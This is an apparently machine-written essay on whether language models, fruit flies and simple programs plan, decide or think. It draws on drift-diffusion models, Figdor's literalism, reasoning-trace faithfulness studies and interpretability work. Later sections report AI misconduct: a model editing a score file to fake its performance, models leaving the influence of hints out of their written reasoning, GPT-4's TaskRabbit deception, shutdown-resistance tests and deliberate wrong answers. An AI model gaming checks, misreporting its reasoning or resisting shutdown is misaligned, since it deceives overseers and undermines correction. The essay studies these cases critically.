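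Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in four models with at most 2.6 billion weights. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin takes this as a limit on where the result holds, not a refutation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger. So some language models plan their rhymes, at least some of the time, and others write good couplets without planning them.

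### Alternatives that the system didn't choose

A rat that turns left at a junction may have compared two routes or may just have a habit of turning left, and the turn alone doesn't show which. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded brain cells whose activity shows where a rat is. At difficult junctions, the activity briefly matched places ahead of the animal, sometimes along one route and then along the other. Sion (2026) discusses the experiment in *Before the Choice* and warns that a signal about a possible future could come from memory, and that even if the brain constructs it on the spot, it might have no effect on the choice.

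According to Sion, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't use. But a probe can sometimes identify an unchosen option by elimination if it can detect which one the model chose. To prevent this, Sion designed pairs of puzzles in which the model made the same choice, but the route continued from a different one of the two options it had rejected. A probe identified the option that continued the route 52.1% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Sion points out that the model may still have had this information without the probe finding it.

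There is good evidence that some language models have internal states about what they will write, but much less evidence that they follow an alternative to its end and reject it, as the block program does. Models trained to reason in writing don't have to do this in their activations, because they can write down an option, reject it if it fails, and try another.

### How well current models solve planning problems

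In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues reported that language models did badly on PlanBench, a set of planning problems whose block puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. Many people concluded that language models couldn't plan. Corrêa and colleagues have since tested newer models on 360 much harder problems of eight types, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They generated new problems so the models couldn't have seen the answers, and checked every plan automatically.

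GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program, although that program had only one processor and 30 minutes per problem. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. Developers have since released newer models, so these results probably understate what the best systems can do now.

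These scores show that the models find valid plans, but not how they find them. Corrêa and colleagues could read Gemini's written reasoning, and in block puzzles Gemini often took every block down to the table and then built the towers. This method always works, and it solves the three-block puzzle in the same three moves as the search without considering any alternatives.

Other problems are hard to solve without looking ahead. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and the conventional planners solved between 17 and 22. In Floortile, robots paint a floor and can't step on a tile they have painted. Gemini solved 25 Floortile problems, and the best conventional planner solved 21. A system probably couldn't do this well if its early moves never depended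 on later ones.

A researcher could check this dependence more directly with pairs of Sokoban puzzles that differ only by one wall, far from the first push. In some pairs the wall would make the usual first push a mistake, and in others it would make no difference. A model that plans should change its first push only when the wall makes that push a mistake.

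## Do flies, neurons and programs make decisions in the sense that people do?

People often make decisions without a plan. A driver approaching a traffic light in clear weather can tell at once whether it is red or green, but in fog she needs longer and sometimes gets it wrong. Zhang (2012) uses this example in *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* to introduce several mathematical models of how people make such choices. One of these models also fits the behaviour of fruit flies, and the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that when biologists say flies decide, they mean it as literally as we do when we say drivers decide. Her argument also matters for machines, because a short program can implement the same model exactly.

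### Evidence that adds up to a choice

In the drift-diffusion model, a single number, *x*, stands for the evidence so far. It starts at 0. Suppose that positive values favour "red" and negative values favour "green". Over each short time *dt*, the evidence changes by

d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*

Here *v* is the drift rate, the average rate at which evidence builds up. It is large in clear weather and small in fog. The term d*W* is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of d*t*, and *s* sets its strength. The driver chooses "red" when *x* reaches +*a* and "green" when it reaches −*a*, so *a* is the amount of evidence she requires. Her reaction time also includes time not spent deciding, such as the time it takes to move her foot.

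If the light is red, *v* is positive, and two formulas follow:

Probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²))

Mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*s*²)

With *v*, *a* and *s* all equal to 1, she is right about 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. The average time follows from the accuracy. The evidence ends at +1 in 88% of cases and at −1 in 12%, so its average endpoint is 0.76. The noise averages out to zero and the drift moves *x* by 1 each second, so a decision takes 0.76 seconds on average.

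| Situation | *v* | *a* | *s* | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Weaker evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| More evidence required | 1 | 2 | 1 | 98% | 1.93 s |

Fog makes the driver slower and less accurate, while caution makes her slower but more accurate. Zhang notes that when the evidence is noisy but steady, no other way of choosing between two options is faster on average for the same error rate. Psychologists have applied the model to tasks such as remembering, recognising words and judging brightness.

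### Fruit flies in a narrow chamber

Gero Miesenböck's laboratory at Oxford trained fruit flies to avoid one concentration of an odour. The researchers then put the flies in a narrow chamber, with that concentration coming from one end and a different one from the other, according to the University of Oxford's *Fruit flies show mark of intelligence in thinking before they act* (2014). DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck reported in *FoxP influences the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision in Drosophila* (2014) that the flies took longer and made more mistakes as the two concentrations became more alike, in quantitative agreement with the drift-diffusion model. DasGupta said in Cherwell's *Oxford research finds that fruit flies think before acting* (2014) that the flies took 1.5 seconds on the easier tasks and up to 3 seconds on harder ones.

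*Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues, 2018), a later paper from the same laboratory, gives more detail. The researchers used electric shocks to train flies to avoid the odour at 20 parts per million. The flies then had to tell it from concentrations between 2 and 18 parts per million, and the researchers measured how long they spent in a zone seven millimetres wide in the middle of the chamber. When they fitted the model, they attributed about 1.3 seconds of this time to processes other than deciding, mostly walking. If that is subtracted from DasGupta's figures, an easy decision would take roughly 0.2 seconds and a hard one up to 1.7.

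Groschner and colleagues also found about 160 cells in the fly's brain where the evidence might add up. As the fly smells the odour, the cells' voltage climbs in small steps until they fire. To test whether these cells help cause the choice, Wong, Talbot and Miesenböck, in *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions*, made them sensitive to red light. In the dark, the flies chose correctly about 97% of the time in the easiest tasks. In the hardest, they took about twice as long and did little better than chance. In other trials, a single 25-millisecond flash raised the cells' voltage slightly, but not enough to make them fire by itself. The flies then chose sooner, especially in hard tasks, and were slightly less accurate, as if the evidence had started closer to the boundary.

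Wong and colleagues also tested a rival model, in which the fly decides when a single whiff is strong enough, without keeping a running total. The drift-diffusion model fitted the data much better.

Part of this research is disputed. The 2014 paper found that flies with mutations in a gene called *FoxP* were slower to make difficult choices, and it traced the gene's effect to these same cells. However, *Identification of FoxP circuits involved in locomotion and object fixation in Drosophila* (Palazzo, Rass and Brembs, 2020) found no *FoxP* activity in that part of the brain. Neither the experiment with light nor the model's fit to the flies' behaviour depends on the gene.

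### Does a model carry its vocabulary with it?

Figdor's view, which she calls literalism, is that psychological words in the science of non-humans refer to the same properties as when we use them of people. Her argument about flies goes roughly like this:

- The drift-diffusion model describes what people do when they decide between two options.
- The same model, with the same variables, successfully predicts what flies do.
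- The simplest explanation is that people and flies share a capacity.
- So when a biologist writes that flies decide, "decide" refers to the same capacity as it does in people.

She compares "decide" with "gold". People used the word "gold" long before chemists discovered gold's atomic structure, and they then adjusted their understanding of the word to fit. Similarly, we learn what deciding is from our own case, but that doesn't make us the standard for it. We learn what vision is the same way, and we still accept that mantis shrimp literally see.

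Literalism is mainly about what sentences like "flies decide" mean. Figdor explains in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that such a sentence could be literal and still be false. It would then be an ordinary scientific mistake, which further experiments could correct.

### Can part of an animal decide?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that many of these sentences are too confused even to be false. They say that a person thinks and her brain doesn't, although she couldn't think without it. In their view, saying that a brain thinks, or that a neuron prefers one signal to another, ascribes to a part something that only the whole can do. They call this the mereological fallacy. Trigg and Kalish (2011) defend a similar position in *Explaining How the Mind Works*, distinguishing what thinking is from what has to happen in a brain to make it possible.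 They argue that we already know what thinking is because we can use the word, and that if we didn't know, scientists couldn't say what they were trying to explain.

This objection applies to saying that the 160 cells decide, but not to saying that the fly does, because a fly is a whole living animal. However, Bennett and Hacker also take human behaviour as the standard for using psychological words, and they describe having a mind as having abilities of intellect and will, especially those of a language user. They would therefore presumably apply few of these words to a fly.

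Figdor answers that a part can sometimes do the same thing as the whole. Planets rotate, and so do atoms. In *Response competition between neurons and antineurons in the mushroom body*, Vrontou, Groschner and colleagues (2021) compare the neurons involved in a choice to jurors. This fits Figdor's point, because a jury decides on a verdict and each juror decides too. So there is no general rule against saying that parts decide, and we have to look at what the particular parts do.

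In the fly, some of the 160 cells respond when the odour gets stronger and others when it gets weaker. Vrontou and colleagues describe how these cells connect to output neurons that move the fly toward or away from an odour. Those connections change when the fly learns that an odour comes before a shock, so a cell that responds to a stronger odour can respond the same way whether or not the fly has learned to avoid that odour. Only the larger system produces a choice that depends on what the fly has learned, which is a good reason to say that the fly decides and its cells don't. But this reason comes from how flies work, and it doesn't show that "the cell decides" is nonsense.

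### Metaphor, or a thinner kind of deciding?

Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, uses evidence about verbs to argue against the idea that biologists are speaking metaphorically when they say that flies and neurons decide. Figdor attributes a view of this kind to Searle. "The earth pirouetted around the sun" sounds like a metaphor because pirouetting is something ballet dancers do, but "the earth rotates" doesn't, although dancers rotate too. If psychological verbs were only for people, most of them should be like "pirouette". Figdor looked at how linguists classify verbs and found that many psychological verbs are more like "rotate". For example, the most common senses of "prefer" aren't restricted to people.

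Writers often put quotation marks around a word that they are stretching. The University of Oxford's announcement says in its first sentence that flies "think", in quotation marks, but it describes their decisions without any. Whoever wrote it seems to have been less comfortable with "think" than with "decide". This supports Figdor about "decide", but it also suggests that we should judge the words one at a time. (A published summary of DasGupta and colleagues' paper goes further and says that flies "deliberate" and "ponder".)

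Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, considers the technical view the strongest competitor to her own. On this view, "decide" is literal for both people and flies but refers to something more limited in flies, somewhat as "cookie" can mean either a biscuit or a piece of code that a website stores on a computer. In one version, biologists use the word only for a pattern of behaviour. In the other, flies have a weaker capacity related to the human one.

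Figdor replies that supporters of the technical view need a reason to draw this line that doesn't assume from the start that real deciding is human deciding. If "decide" names only a pattern of behaviour in flies, they need to explain why it names something more in people, whose behaviour fits the same equations. If the fly's capacity is a weaker version of the human one, someone has to show which features of human deciding are essential to deciding and which are merely human. She also uses a test for ambiguity, in which one verb is applied to two different subjects. "The child and the computer both stored a cookie" sounds like a pun, but "infants and neurons both prefer something" does not.

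This test can't settle the matter, because a sentence can sound natural even if the things it describes have little in common. Supporters of the technical view can also point to what we infer from the word "decide". If a woman decides to take a taxi, we expect that she had some reason and would reconsider if she heard that the fare had doubled. When biologists say that a fly decided, they can predict how long it took and how often flies get such choices wrong, but they don't expect it to weigh anything much like a doubled fare. Figdor could answer that weighing such things is part of how humans decide and isn't required for deciding in general.

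The disagreement is easier to handle if we separate deciding *that* something is so from deciding *to* do something. The driver in the fog decides that the light is red, but she may have decided years ago to stop at red lights. The drift-diffusion model was developed for quick choices between two options, many of them judgements about what is so, and the fly's task is similar. The fly has to tell which odour it learned to avoid, and its training has already settled what to do about it. The experiments therefore give good support to the claim that flies decide which odour is which much as people do, but much less to the claim that they decide what to do in the way a person chooses between a bus and a taxi.

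### Drayson's two objections

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, doubts that a model's success shows even this much. Equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of traffic, because speed and density are related in a similar way in both, but nobody infers that traffic is a liquid. Psychologists already assumed that people make decisions when they built the drift-diffusion model to describe how. Drayson argues that Figdor needs to explain why the model's fit should show that flies decide, when it wasn't what showed that people do.

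The two formulas also apply to a grain of pollen in water, which doesn't make decisions. Water molecules knock the grain about at random while a slow current carries it in one direction, so its position changes by drift plus noise, as *x* does. If we put a sticky wall at an equal distance on either side of it, we can use the formulas to calculate how often the grain will reach each wall and how long it will take.

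Figdor accepts that if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, this would be some evidence that the water makes decisions, but she thinks we would have legitimate scientific reasons to reject that conclusion. Drayson replies that we may also have such reasons to deny that flies make decisions. Psychologists also describe decision-making as a series of steps in which a person identifies a goal, recalls the available options, picks a strategy and evaluates the options. Other models describe how particular brain areas carry this out. Drayson says that these models don't apply to flies, which lack the necessary reasoning skills and brain structures. Figdor considers such models biased toward humans, but Drayson points out that psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model for people too.

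Drayson's point about brain structures is weaker than it looks. Flies don't have the brain area where monkeys seem to accumulate evidence, but they do have cells that appear to do the same job, and Wong and colleagues changed the flies' choices by manipulating those cells. These cells also give us a reason to treat flies differently from pollen, because their voltage carries information about the odour, the fly uses that information to choose, and the fly can be wrong. The pollen grain reaches one wall 88% of the time, but its position isn't evidence of anything, so reaching that wall doesn't make it correct.

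The point about reasoning steps is stronger, but it also applies to some human decisions. The driver in the fog doesn't recall her options or pick a strategy, so either she isn't deciding in the full sense or deciding doesn't require every step. In a review of Figdor's book, the philosopher Joulia Smortchkova suggests something like the first view. She argues that the models are already very abstract when scientists apply them to people, so applying "decide" to flies may just extend a technical term that already differed from the everyday word.

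Drayson also objects to Figdor's view that our concept of deciding used to be centred on humans and that science is changing it. Even if flies do decide, she argues, we may only have discovered that there are more deciders than we thought, without changing what "decide" means. She doubts that philosophers' theories of mind were ever so human-centred, since functionalism is notorious for allowing that Martians and entire nations could have minds. And she repeats Block's warning that a theory can also be too liberal about what has a mind.

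### A program that follows the equations

Figdor discusses mostly living things, but she says this restriction is empirical and may be temporary, given advances in artificial intelligence. A short program can follow the model more closely than any fly does. The program sets *x* to 0, adds *v*/1000 and a small random number every thousandth of a second, and stops when *x* passes 1 or −1. If the programmer sets *v* to 1 and gives the noise the right strength, the program will stop at the positive boundary about 88% of the time.

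A program that simulates a decision may or may not be making one, because simulating something is only sometimes the same as doing it. A program that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything, but a program that simulates adding 5 and 7 does add them. Deciding might be more like adding, since it doesn't seem to require any particular chemistry.

But this program, like the pollen grain, has nothing to decide about. The programmer typed in the value of *v*, so *x* isn't evidence for or against anything, and neither boundary is the right one. Since the program still fits the equations perfectly, the equations must leave out whatever makes *x* count as evidence.

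Suppose we install the program in the delivery robot, and *v* comes from a camera that looks down the east corridor in poor light. A clear corridor tends to push *x* up and a blocked one tends to push it down. The robot goes east if *x* reaches one boundary and west if it reaches the other. The code that adds up the numbers hasn't changed, but *x* now carries information about the corridor, the robot uses it, and the robot can be wrong. If flies decide which odour is which, it is hard to deny that the robot decides whether the corridor is clear, unless deciding also requires having something at stake, as enactivists might say. A literalist who accepts, because of the model, that flies decide should be ready to accept that some quite simple machines do too.

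Zhang also points out that a person can set her own decision boundary, which a basic version of the program can't do. She can wait for more evidence when a mistake would be serious and decide faster when it wouldn't. In the robot, the boundary *a* stays where the engineer set it. A robot that raised *a* itself when it was carrying something fragile would control more of its own decision.

### A loan with a fixed cut-off

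A bank might use a simple rule for loans that gives each applicant points for income, savings and past repayments, then approves those with 600 points or more and refuses the rest. The drift-diffusion model doesn't fit this rule, because nothing builds up over time, there is no noise, and a decision on an applicant with 601 points takes no longer than one on an applicant with 900.

The bank could easily replace it with a rule that fits better. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and the program checks their documents one at a time. Each document in order doubles the odds that the applicant will repay, and each one with a problem halves them. The program approves the loan when the odds reach 8 to 1 in favour and refuses it when they reach 8 to 1 against. Three documents are enough if all are in order, but a mixed file takes more. If the odds are accurate, the program is right eight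 times out of nine and checks seven documents on average. This rule is a step-by-step version of the drift-diffusion model.

The main difference between the two programs is that the second stops reading once it has enough information. This makes it more efficient, but it doesn't seem to be what separates deciding on a loan from merely producing an answer. So "decide" probably doesn't mean fitting the model, because then the second program would decide on loans and the first wouldn't.

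A loan officer with discretion can notice that an applicant fell into debt because of an illness, ask for a letter from her new employer, and conclude that the usual rule would be unfair to her. A clerk who has to reject everyone with fewer than 600 points might tell the same applicant that he is sorry but it isn't his decision. He would be right, even though he has beliefs and desires of his own. The bank decided how to treat such applicants when it chose the cut-off, and the clerk only applies that decision, as a program would.

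The fixed rule also does badly on McCarthy's test, under which an action is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Nothing in the rule serves as an intention, so if the bank becomes more worried about bad loans, someone has to change the cut-off. A language model could read about the bank's new worry in its instructions and refuse more doubtful applicants, much as the models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments changed their answers when the stated consequences of a mistake changed. Its recommendation would then depend on an aim as well as on the applicant's file. The aim would still be the bank's, but that is also true when the loan officer decides on the bank's behalf.

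## Is a model's written reasoning thinking, and should researchers call it that?

Many language models now write out pages of working before they answer a question, and companies often label this text "thinking". In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century, people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion, and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart after five minutes.

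### Does it matter how people now use the word?

Turing predicted that people would one day speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This has partly come true: people often speak this way, though many others still contradict them. But usage alone can't show that machines think, and Turing thought it absurd to settle his question with an opinion poll.

A word can spread because people discover that new things have the property it always named, as Figdor thinks has happened with "decide" and flies. It can also spread because its meaning changes. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living, and its meaning changed when people began using it for machines. If "think" has come to mean "write some working before answering", then these models do think, but it doesn't follow that they do what a woman does when she works out that she should take a taxi.

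Ludwig Wittgenstein also doubted that experiments could settle the question. In section 360 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines someone insisting that a machine can't think, and asks whether this is an empirical statement. He answers that it isn't, because we say that something thinks only if it is a human being or like one. He adds that we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of spirits. He makes a similar remark in section 281 about seeing, hearing and being conscious. Bennett and Hacker rely on that remark when they object to saying that brains think.

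Wittgenstein doesn't specify how much, or in which respects, something must be like a person for us to say it thinks. A chatbot is like a person in conversation but in little else. But he advises us to look at the word "think" as a tool, so we might ask what people use it for. If I hear that a colleague thought about a problem before answering, I expect her answer to be better for it. I also expect that she can tell me how she reached it, and that she would have answered differently if one of her steps had come out differently. Researchers can check whether a model's written reasoning meets the same expectations.

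### How models learn to write before they answer

Developers call these systems reasoning models. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) use DeepSeek's R1 to explain how they are trained. The developers start with an ordinary language model and give it problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes some text, which Kambhampati and colleagues call intermediate tokens, and then writes its answer in a marked place. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the whole sequence more likely if the answer is correct and less likely if it is wrong.

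The training procedure usually rewards only the answer, so nothing directly requires the text before it to be correct, relevant or even readable. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its working. DeepSeek retrained it on working that people could read, and its answers became less accurate, according to Kambhampati and colleagues.

### Does the writing improve the answer?

Writing out its reasoning usually helps a model answer correctly, and Kambhampati and colleagues don't dispute this. One plausible reason is that a model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token. If it writes down that 4 plus 17 is 21, it can use the 21 when calculating later tokens and doesn't have to solve the whole problem at once. But written reasoning doesn't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same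 series on three sets of questions about people's mental states. The reasoning models did better on one set, but the ordinary models did better in every comparison on another and in most comparisons on the third.

Even when the text helps, its apparent meaning may not be the reason. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment from *Beyond Semantics* (2025) that trained networks to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search program called A* had explored it, and the correct path. The researchers could check automatically whether a record written by the network was a valid A* search leading to its path. Whether the record was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct, especially for mazes unlike those in training.

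They then swapped the records between mazes, so that each maze came with its own correct path but with the search from a different maze. Networks trained on these examples found paths as well as the others, or better. Accuracy dropped only when the training examples mixed correct and swapped records. It is as if a student got all his sums right while copying his working from someone else's homework. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the networks benefit from having a consistent pattern to fit, whatever it means. They also speculate that intermediate tokens work like an addition to the prompt:

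P(correct answer | task + added text) > P(correct answer | task)

The added text can satisfy this inequality without making sense to any reader. Its length isn't a reliable sign of effort either. A network trained on complicated mazes often wrote an extremely long record when the researchers gave it a space with no walls, where A* would hardly need to search.

These experiments show that written reasoning can improve a model's answers even when the reasoning is invalid, but they don't show that this happens in large models. The maze networks learned to imitate records they were given, whereas a model that learns from rewards writes its own text. If its later steps depend on an intermediate result of 21, writing 12 by mistake will tend to lose it the reward. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that rewards also made their maze networks more accurate, without necessarily making the records more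 valid.

A more direct test would be to stop a large model after it has written that 21 times 2 is 42, change the 42 to 52, and let it go on to add 7. If it answers 59 instead of 49, it is using the written steps. If it goes back and corrects the 52, that is also evidence that it uses them.

### Does the writing report how the model got its answer?

A model could use everything it wrote and still leave out something that influenced it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested for this by giving models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". Chua and Evans looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning described the hint's effect. Merely repeating the professor's opinion didn't count.

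One study compared three reasoning models with several ordinary models, which also wrote out some working but hadn't had the same training. In one version of the test, a black square marked the correct answer in a series of easy sample questions, then a possibly wrong answer in the real question.

| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
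| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The ordinary DeepSeek model, which has the same base as R1, disclosed the professor's influence only 7% of the time. So reasoning models disclose such influences much more often, but they still leave out a great deal. The percentages are also rough, because the hint may not have caused every switch. Models changed 1 to 5% of their answers without any hint, compared with about 10 to 30% with one. Chua and Evans add that their tasks are artificial, and that disclosing hints is only one part of reporting accurately.

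Chua and Evans suspect that older training methods taught models not to mention hints. Developers often trained ordinary models with a program that scored the whole response, including the written reasoning, according to what people seemed to prefer. When they had GPT-4o do the scoring, it gave higher scores to responses that didn't mention the hint.

The text shown to users may reveal even less than the full working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of twelve reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the working acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the original working. They also report a study in which reading a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

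People also leave things out when they explain their choices. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. An incomplete report like theirs is a poor guide to how someone reached an answer, but it doesn't show that the person reached it without thinking.

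### Is the process thinking?

To be thinking in the sense in which a woman thinks when she sees rain and decides on a taxi, a model would have to reach its answer because its earlier states support it. (Maturana's definition of thinking asks for less.)

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends the common usage. It argues that imitating the steps people take when they think through a problem is itself reasoning, because it can produce new information. It compares this imitation to the quick judgements people routinely make from experience.

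An imitation can be the real thing, since simulating addition is adding. But producing new information isn't enough to make written reasoning count as thinking. The networks trained on swapped records produced correct paths through new mazes, but a record that isn't a valid search of a maze can hardly be a reason for taking a particular path through it.

Kambhampati and colleagues also object to the excitement over an "aha" that R1 wrote mid-solution. A person may say "aha" because she has suddenly realised something, but they argue that the model has no such internal state, and that its next round of calculation differs only in having one more token of text to process. They are right that the word alone doesn't show that anything else happened. But a model may have other internal states that function as thoughts, and researchers have to look at its activations to find out.

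### Steps that the model doesn't write down

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched Anthropic's Claude models for patterns of activation that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. They measured how a tiny change at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

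J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here *h*_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position *t*, *t*′ is the same position or a later one, and E means the average. Multiplying a list of activations by J_ℓ and converting the result into word scores shows which words those activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging separates this general tendency from the activations' effect in one particular text.

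In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It answered 8, and "spider" scored highly in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

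Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the number, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the pattern for "spider" simply contained a bit of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Other abilities don't depend on these patterns. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, removing the most active patterns left the model fluent but reduced its performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero.

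This is good evidence that some language models take steps for a reason without writing them out. The fact that the animal is a spider supports the answer 8, and the model gives that answer because of an internal state that stands for the spider. This is a very short piece of thinking, though. Even Grzankowski and colleagues, who accept that language models have beliefs in an undemanding sense, urge caution about attributing rational deliberation to them.

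The swaps also fail often. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, they produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The basic form of the method finds only concepts that the model can name with a single token. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings in a model that anyone can download.

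Interpreting a single word is harder than detecting it. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" scored highly while it typed the false figures, and Anthropic takes this to reveal the model's intention. But the same word could be part of a plan to manipulate the score, a description of what the model was doing, or a judgement that it was wrong. The pattern for Paris that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found raised the same problem. (Anthropic says that none of these experiments shows whether Claude feels anything.)

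### A routine called UNDERSTAND

Anthropic calls the contents of these patterns "thoughts" and describes a word as being on the model's mind. Drew McDermott warned against a similar habit in his 1976 article *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers liked to give parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott argued that a researcher who calls his main routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. He suggested that the researcher call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something. McDermott also thought that the name of an early program, the General Problem Solver, had caused a lot of needless excitement.

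In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But the researchers hadn't worked out how often apes would produce such apt combinations by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but consisted only of repeated requests for an orange.

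Summerfield and colleagues think much scheming research relies on anecdotes. In one well-known story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep bots out. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

They also want better control conditions. Some researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its task no matter what and to shut itself down, and report how often it resists shutdown. These researchers could instead tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If it wavers just as much over desserts, the sinister story alarms people but doesn't explain the wavering.

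According to Summerfield and colleagues, a system deceives someone only if it misleads them with false information while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the truth. Suppose a model tells a traveller that her train leaves at 9:15 when it really leaves at 9:05. The model may just be mistaken. To show that it deceived her, researchers would need evidence that an internal state represented 9:05 while it wrote 9:15. A line such as "I'll tell her 9:15 instead" in its written reasoning would be suggestive, but Summerfield and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on such text. Editing the model's activations, as researchers did with the Othello board and the spider, could provide stronger evidence.

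Even then, the model might only be playing a part its instructions gave it. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, whose performances as gangsters don't tell us how they behave off stage. So a researcher would also have to find out whether the model misleads people when nobody has set up a story that calls for it.

### What a refusal to use mental words can hide

Summerfield and colleagues accept that mental vocabulary can be part of a reasonable description of a model. Refusing to use it can also mislead. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that people who call a model "just autocomplete" mistake a fact about its training for a full account of what it can do. He also criticises people who take fluent writing as evidence of beliefs and desires. He recommends describing capabilities functionally, by saying which tasks a system performs reliably.

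But a list of tasks can miss what the results have in common. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers told a model to give wrong answers whenever correct ones might reveal dangerous information, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues reply that this is hardly alarming, since the model was only following instructions. Yet the description "it gives more wrong answers after this instruction" leaves out something important, because it would also be true of a model that the instruction had confused.

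Saying that a model "knows the answers and is withholding them" leads to further predictions. If each question has four options, a model that has lost track of the answers and guesses should be right about a quarter of the time, while one that is withholding them could score close to zero. The withholding model should also answer correctly as soon as the instruction is removed, and perhaps use the same facts in a task where they seem harmless. If all of this happens, avoiding the word "knows" only makes the description longer, but if it doesn't, researchers should drop the word. This is consistent with McDermott's advice that researchers earn the name UNDERSTAND before using it.

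Calling a model's written reasoning "thinking" leads people to expect that the steps produced the answer and leave out nothing important. The maze networks cast doubt on whether the steps produce the answer, and the hint experiments show that they often leave out something important. Researchers therefore have a better case for saying that a model thought of a spider than for calling its written reasoning "thinking".
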